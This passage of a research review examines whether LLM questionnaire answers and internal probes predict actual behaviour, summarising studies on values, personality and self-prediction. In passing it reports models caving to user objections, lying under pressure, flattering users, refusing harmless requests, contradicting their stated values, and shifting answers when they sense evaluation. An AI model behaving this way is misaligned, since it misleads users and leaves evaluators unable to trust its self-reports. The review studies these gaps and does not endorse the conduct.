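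These results fit the second row of the table best. The probe readings changed with the role, so they don't show a private opinion that persists while the model plays someone else. They also don't seem to reflect only knowledge of what each side says, because the model has that knowledge in every role, yet the readings still matched whichever view it was playing. The reading without a role then measures the default assistant's position, which is what most studies of opinions are meant to measure.

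The probes may partly detect the answer the model is about to give, because they read the activity at the end of the prompt, just before it responds. The roles also changed how concepts relate to each other. With no role, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad". In the liberal role, liberal words tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and in the conservative role, conservative words did (0.79). A direction found in one role may therefore mean something different in another, so a probe built from imitated politicians may not measure the same thing in a model's ordinary answers.

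Kozlowski and colleagues varied the role but not the other two conditions in the table. Adding the condition with further training would be the most informative, because further training changes the model's own answer while leaving its knowledge of conservatives largely intact. Zhang addresses a related question in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* by steering a model along directions like those Kim and colleagues found and measuring the effect on other political tasks, including detecting political bias, which mainly requires knowledge.

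## Testing whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

A model's rating of security on a six-point scale matters mainly because it might indicate what the model will tell a user about savings, crime or travel. Internal probes can't confirm this, because most examine only the activity around a single answer. Researchers can test it more directly by measuring the model's behaviour separately and checking whether the scores predict it. Several teams have done this since 2025, and most found that the scores predict very little. How much this undermines questionnaires depends on how noisy the measurements were and what the researchers counted as behaviour.

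### Four kinds of validity evidence

Content validity means that the items cover the whole construct and little else. A security questionnaire that asks only about burglary, for example, leaves out savings and illness. Researchers can check content validity by having people judge what each item measures, but Ye and colleagues note that researchers rarely do this for items written or generated for models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into scenarios and kept a scenario only if three people agreed that it tested the original statement, which removed 8% of the scenarios. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the raters rejected 87% of these pairs, which suggests that they were paying attention.

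Structural validity means that items for the same value receive similar answers and items for opposing values do not. The structures that researchers find in models' answers often differ from those in people's answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

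Convergent validity is agreement between different methods. A model that scores high on security in Schwartz's portraits should also favour security in its choices and free text. This agreement is informative only if the methods have different weaknesses, since two multiple-choice tests can agree just because the model prefers the first option in both.

A test has criterion validity if its results predict something outside the test, such as how often a model advises users to turn down a risky job. Most of the recent dispute is about criterion validity. Ye and colleagues also ask whether the process that produces an answer fits the construct, which is a question for internal methods.

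### Why a reliable questionnaire can be invalid

A common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how strongly the items of a questionnaire go together. For $k$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ with each other, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With 16 items and an average correlation of 0.48, alpha is about 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But a high alpha doesn't explain why the items correlate. Suppose developers train their models to describe themselves as cautious, some more strongly than others. The strongly trained models will agree with all 16 items about caution, and the rest will agree less. The items will then correlate, and repeating the questionnaire will rank the models in the same order. But if a different part of the training determines which requests a model refuses, the score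 won't predict refusals.

### How noise weakens a correlation

A weak correlation between a questionnaire and behaviour doesn't prove that the questionnaire is invalid. Random error makes scores more spread out without making them rise and fall together, so it pulls the correlation toward zero. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \cdot \text{rel}_Y}$$

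Suppose the true correlation between self-rated caution and cautious behaviour is 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of behaviour has one of 0.5, the correlation will appear as

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.34$$

Chance adds further uncertainty when the sample is small. With 25 models and an expected correlation of 0.34, the observed correlation can easily fall between about −0.07 and 0.64. Critics of questionnaires therefore have to show that the gap is larger than noise would produce. They can divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula to estimate the true one, or report the highest correlation that the noise would allow. Neither method works well when the behavioural measure is very unreliable, because the correction then magnifies chance results too.

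### Values in replies and in described actions

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with the replies that models are likely to give to everyday requests. They tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The questionnaires were a long and a short version of Schwartz's portraits, and a long and a short test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

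To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely such replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it. The researchers calculated the probability of each reply in each model and averaged the log probabilities for each value and trait.

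The long and short versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Rankings from the replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. For personality, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. The comparison slightly favours the questionnaires, because the short versions are largely abridgements of the long ones.

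On the long values questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% for randomly assigned labels. For the replies, the value expressed explained no more of the variation than random labels did. If a model's probabilities for replies that express the same value have nothing in common, their average may be mostly noise, which would correlate weakly with any questionnaire.

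When Song and colleagues replaced the models' probabilities with ratings from people held out from the analysis, the value labels did explain more than chance. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which replies they identified with. The replies can therefore carry information about values, and the absence of a pattern is specific to the models. The models may have no general values, or the probability of a fixed text may be a poor way to detect them because it also depends on style and length, though the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length.

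In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values models state with their choices between described actions. They combined 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and politics, into 132 settings, and tested 56 of Schwartz's specific values in each. A model first stated whether it agreed with a value in a given setting. In a separate prompt, it chose between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. When the value was social power and the setting was health in Nigeria, the action expressing the value was to choose the family's doctor and make everyone follow the recommendation. GPT-4o mini rejected social power in this setting but chose that action.

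The researchers tested seven models and measured agreement between statements and actions with an F1 score, which averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The raw counts look better, with GPT-4o mini's statement and action conflicting in 1,144 of 7,392 cases (15.5%). The figures differ because the researchers coded disagreement with a value as 1, so the F1 score probably measures how well actions match statements for the values a model rejects. The two figures together imply that GPT-4o mini rejected the value in roughly a fifth of cases. A program that always acted in favour of the value would therefore match the model's statements about 80% of the time, only slightly less often than the model's own actions did.

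As in the earlier comparison of survey answers with rated actions, the model only reads about the actions, so the study is better evidence of consistency than of what a model does for a user.

### Habits and advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues used scenarios closer to ordinary use. They took statements from tests of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as general advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so when upset with someone. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with 155 reworded statements and gave advice in 2,262 scenarios based on them. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All ten people who judged this scenario preferred to wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

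The prompt required a short reply that recommended one action, because models otherwise tended to hedge. When the researchers compared these recommendations with the models' self-reports, they used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that a model couldn't simply follow an obvious social norm. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios.

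This contrast is weaker than it seems, because the midpoint of an agreement scale need not correspond to a rate of 50%. Someone who usually thinks before acting may still choose the quicker option in half of the dilemmas if they are finely balanced. The stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. However, the researchers show this in plots without correlation coefficients or estimates of reliability, so it is hard to judge how far the mismatch exceeds what noise would produce.

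Contreras dealt with noise more thoroughly and tested whether questionnaires fail because they ask about human traits. He wrote 300 items about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users and adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models each answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, or factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

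To provide a sample of its behaviour, each model replied five times to each of 20 ordinary requests. Three language models acted as judges and rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The judges' ratings correlated moderately with the human ratings, at an average of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at an average of only 0.09.

The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so correlations with them could have reached about 0.55 to 0.78. After correction for noise, four of the five correlations remained between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth, for verbosity, rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but its confidence interval included zero. Self-rated verbosity also didn't reliably predict how many words a model wrote.

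The evidence against a substantial relationship between self-reports and behaviour is strongest for guardedness. People and judges agreed well about which models were cautious (0.63), but self-reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.16, is only about 0.2 after correction. For responsiveness and boldness, the corrected upper end is nearly 0.7, so a substantial relationship remains possible. Because the study covered only 25 models, the average across the five factors is better evidence than most of the individual results.

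On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference could be due to chance, because Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. It is still a good reason not to validate a questionnaire with a model judge alone, since the judge and the tested model may share an idea of what a good assistant is like.

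### Predicting one's own behaviour

A questionnaire about habits indirectly asks a model to predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions directly, using nine sets of behavioural tests. They tested nine models from six developers, plus versions of three of those models with reasoning switched on. In one test, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each school subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates, then calculated how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates. They did the same for discrimination, lying under pressure and other behaviours.

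When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04. Describing the decision as a conflict between the model's stated values raised it only to 0.09, and showing the model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The typical prediction reached only 27% of the highest correlation the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the measured behaviour.

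The most useful control was to ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. With the test questions shown, this predicted a model's behaviour about as well (0.28) as asking the model about itself. The average of other models' answers about themselves was a slightly better predictor (0.35), and the average measured behaviour of those models was much better (0.53). A model's self-description therefore seems to consist mostly of general knowledge about AI assistants.

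This control also matters for studies that report successful predictions. If nearly all assistants refuse to help with weapons, a model that says it would refuse will be correct, but so will someone who guesses this without testing the model. A model's predictions show self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than such guesses.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their descriptions of themselves were partly out of date.

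### What these studies imply for opinions

None of the five studies compares an opinion item with behaviour on the same issue, so their relevance to opinions varies.

| Study | What it measures | What it compares the scores across | Relevance to opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Values and personality | Values or traits within one model | Indirect: the requests concern everyday life more than policy |
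| Shen, Clark and Mitra | Values | Values and settings within one model | Some: politics and inequality are among the topics, but the actions are personal |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Personality | Models, and statements within one model | Little |
| Contreras | Habits | Models | Some: boldness and deference affect whether a model takes a side at all |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Habits, and a few decisions framed as value conflicts | Situations within one model | Little, except for giving in to users who object |

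The column on comparisons matters because a questionnaire could predict behaviour in one comparison but not in another. A model's answers might correctly show that it gives in to users more often than other models do, without showing which subjects it does this in most.

Opinion items may predict behaviour better than value items because they can concern the same policy as the behaviour, as when a model answers an item on the retirement age and then writes an essay about it. In people, an attitude to a specific act usually predicts that act better than a general attitude does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between closed and open questions on political topics, which is higher than any of the average correlations between questionnaires and behaviour in this section. But both formats asked directly about the issue. A stronger test would compare a model's answer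 to the retirement item with the advice it gives a user who is planning a pension and hasn't mentioned politics.

### Competing explanations for the gap

#### Social desirability

Social desirability bias is the tendency to describe oneself in a way that others approve of. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the standard tests for it, which include statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees with this is probably exaggerating. The test is less suitable for chatbots, because many of them apologise after even a slight objection, so the statement might be true of them.

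*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias by giving a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Contreras, the scores moved toward the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models saw more items, and they moved further in more capable models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) similarly reports that answers shift once models can infer that someone is evaluating them.

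The bias affects the level of the scores, but this alone doesn't explain weak correlations. If every model overstated its caution by one point, the ranking of models would stay the same. The bias weakens a correlation only if some models exaggerate more than others or if most scores cluster at the top of the scale. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. The test questions reduced this difference to 9 points, but the models still showed hardly any knowledge specific to themselves.

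#### Recognising what an item measures

A model may answer a questionnaire consistently because the wording of the items reveals which trait they measure. Song and colleagues asked models which value or trait each item measured. The models did well on questionnaire items (average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83) but very badly on everyday replies (0.09).

The researchers then rewrote 84 items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the personality traits fell from 49% to 24%. For values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Answers to the rewritten items also agreed somewhat better with the everyday replies. Recognition of the trait being tested therefore explains part of the consistency in the personality scores,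 but the evidence for values is weaker. The rewritten items may also measure the traits less well, which would itself reduce consistency.

#### Human constructs

Human questionnaires might fail to predict models' behaviour because models don't vary along human traits. Ye and colleagues compare giving models these questionnaires to using a test in another culture without checking that its concepts exist there. But Contreras's items about chatbots' own habits predicted behaviour no better than human questionnaires did, which is the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

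The study isn't conclusive, however, because the five factors came from the models' self-descriptions. They show which self-descriptions go together, but the models' actual habits may group differently. An instrument with factors based on ratings of the models' replies would be a better test.

#### Too little difference between models

Correlations shrink when the respondents are similar. If a correlation is 0.5 in a varied group, and a less varied group has only half the spread in questionnaire scores, the correlation falls to

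$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.28$$

This is a concern when comparing models. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models in the scenarios on which people disagreed. On average, at least 83% of the replies recommended the same action.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself. If $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise allows, the share specific to the model is

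$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

This share was about 0.04 for differences in difficulty between school subjects, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. It was about 0.97 in a test of whether agents follow company policies, so similarity between models can't explain the weak predictions in that test, though long tasks are also harder to predict from a description. Similarity also doesn't explain the result for guardedness, because human raters saw clear differences between models on that trait.

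#### Behaviour that depends on the situation

General scores predict single acts poorly, in people as well as in models, but averaging behaviour over many situations helps. If one reply measures caution with a reliability of 0.1, the average of 20 equally informative replies has a reliability of about 0.69. The human ratings in the study by Contreras covered only about 12 replies per model, so more replies might have revealed a stronger relationship.

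His questionnaire also included items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements about the same habits. This suggests that part of the gap already exists between question formats, before any real behaviour is involved. But dependence on the situation can't explain the whole gap, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for a separate prediction for each situation and the models still did poorly.

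### When personality scores are valid

Some studies have found good evidence for validity. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They put many persona descriptions before the items so that each model simulated a population of respondents. Contreras reports that the largest instruction-tuned models reached correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits. Prompts that described a personality also shifted the models' writing in the expected direction.

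In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) build personas from the same expanded list of 104 adjective pairs. They find that these personas affect capabilities and safety, so personality prompts can evidently change more than questionnaire answers.

These results and the negative ones can both be correct because the differences in scores come from different sources. Suppose the questionnaire score is $P + q$ and the behaviour score is $P + b$, where $P$ is the effect of the persona, and $q$ and $b$ are unrelated tendencies of the model. If $q$ and $b$ have the same variance $V_D$, and $P$ varies independently of both with variance $V_P$, the correlation is

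$$r = \frac{V_P}{V_P + V_D}$$

With strong personas, $V_P$ might be 9 and $V_D$ 1, giving a correlation of 0.9. Without personas, $V_P$ and the correlation are both 0. The same questionnaire can therefore show whether a model is playing an extravert without showing which of two models is more extraverted by default.

This explanation works best when the prompt names the trait. Song and colleagues instead used demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or someone with right-wing views, and compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The similarity between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.60 for answers to the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the likely replies.

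One possible reason is that the models reacted to being given a role without adapting their everyday replies to the particular role. For the replies, the similarity was 0.65 with a left-wing persona and −0.69 with a right-wing one, and the pattern was much the same for women and men. If the differences between opposite human groups point in opposite directions, we would expect this pattern when both personas change the replies in a similar way. A questionnaire would not reveal this failure to adapt, because the model can tell from the items which values the role should affect.
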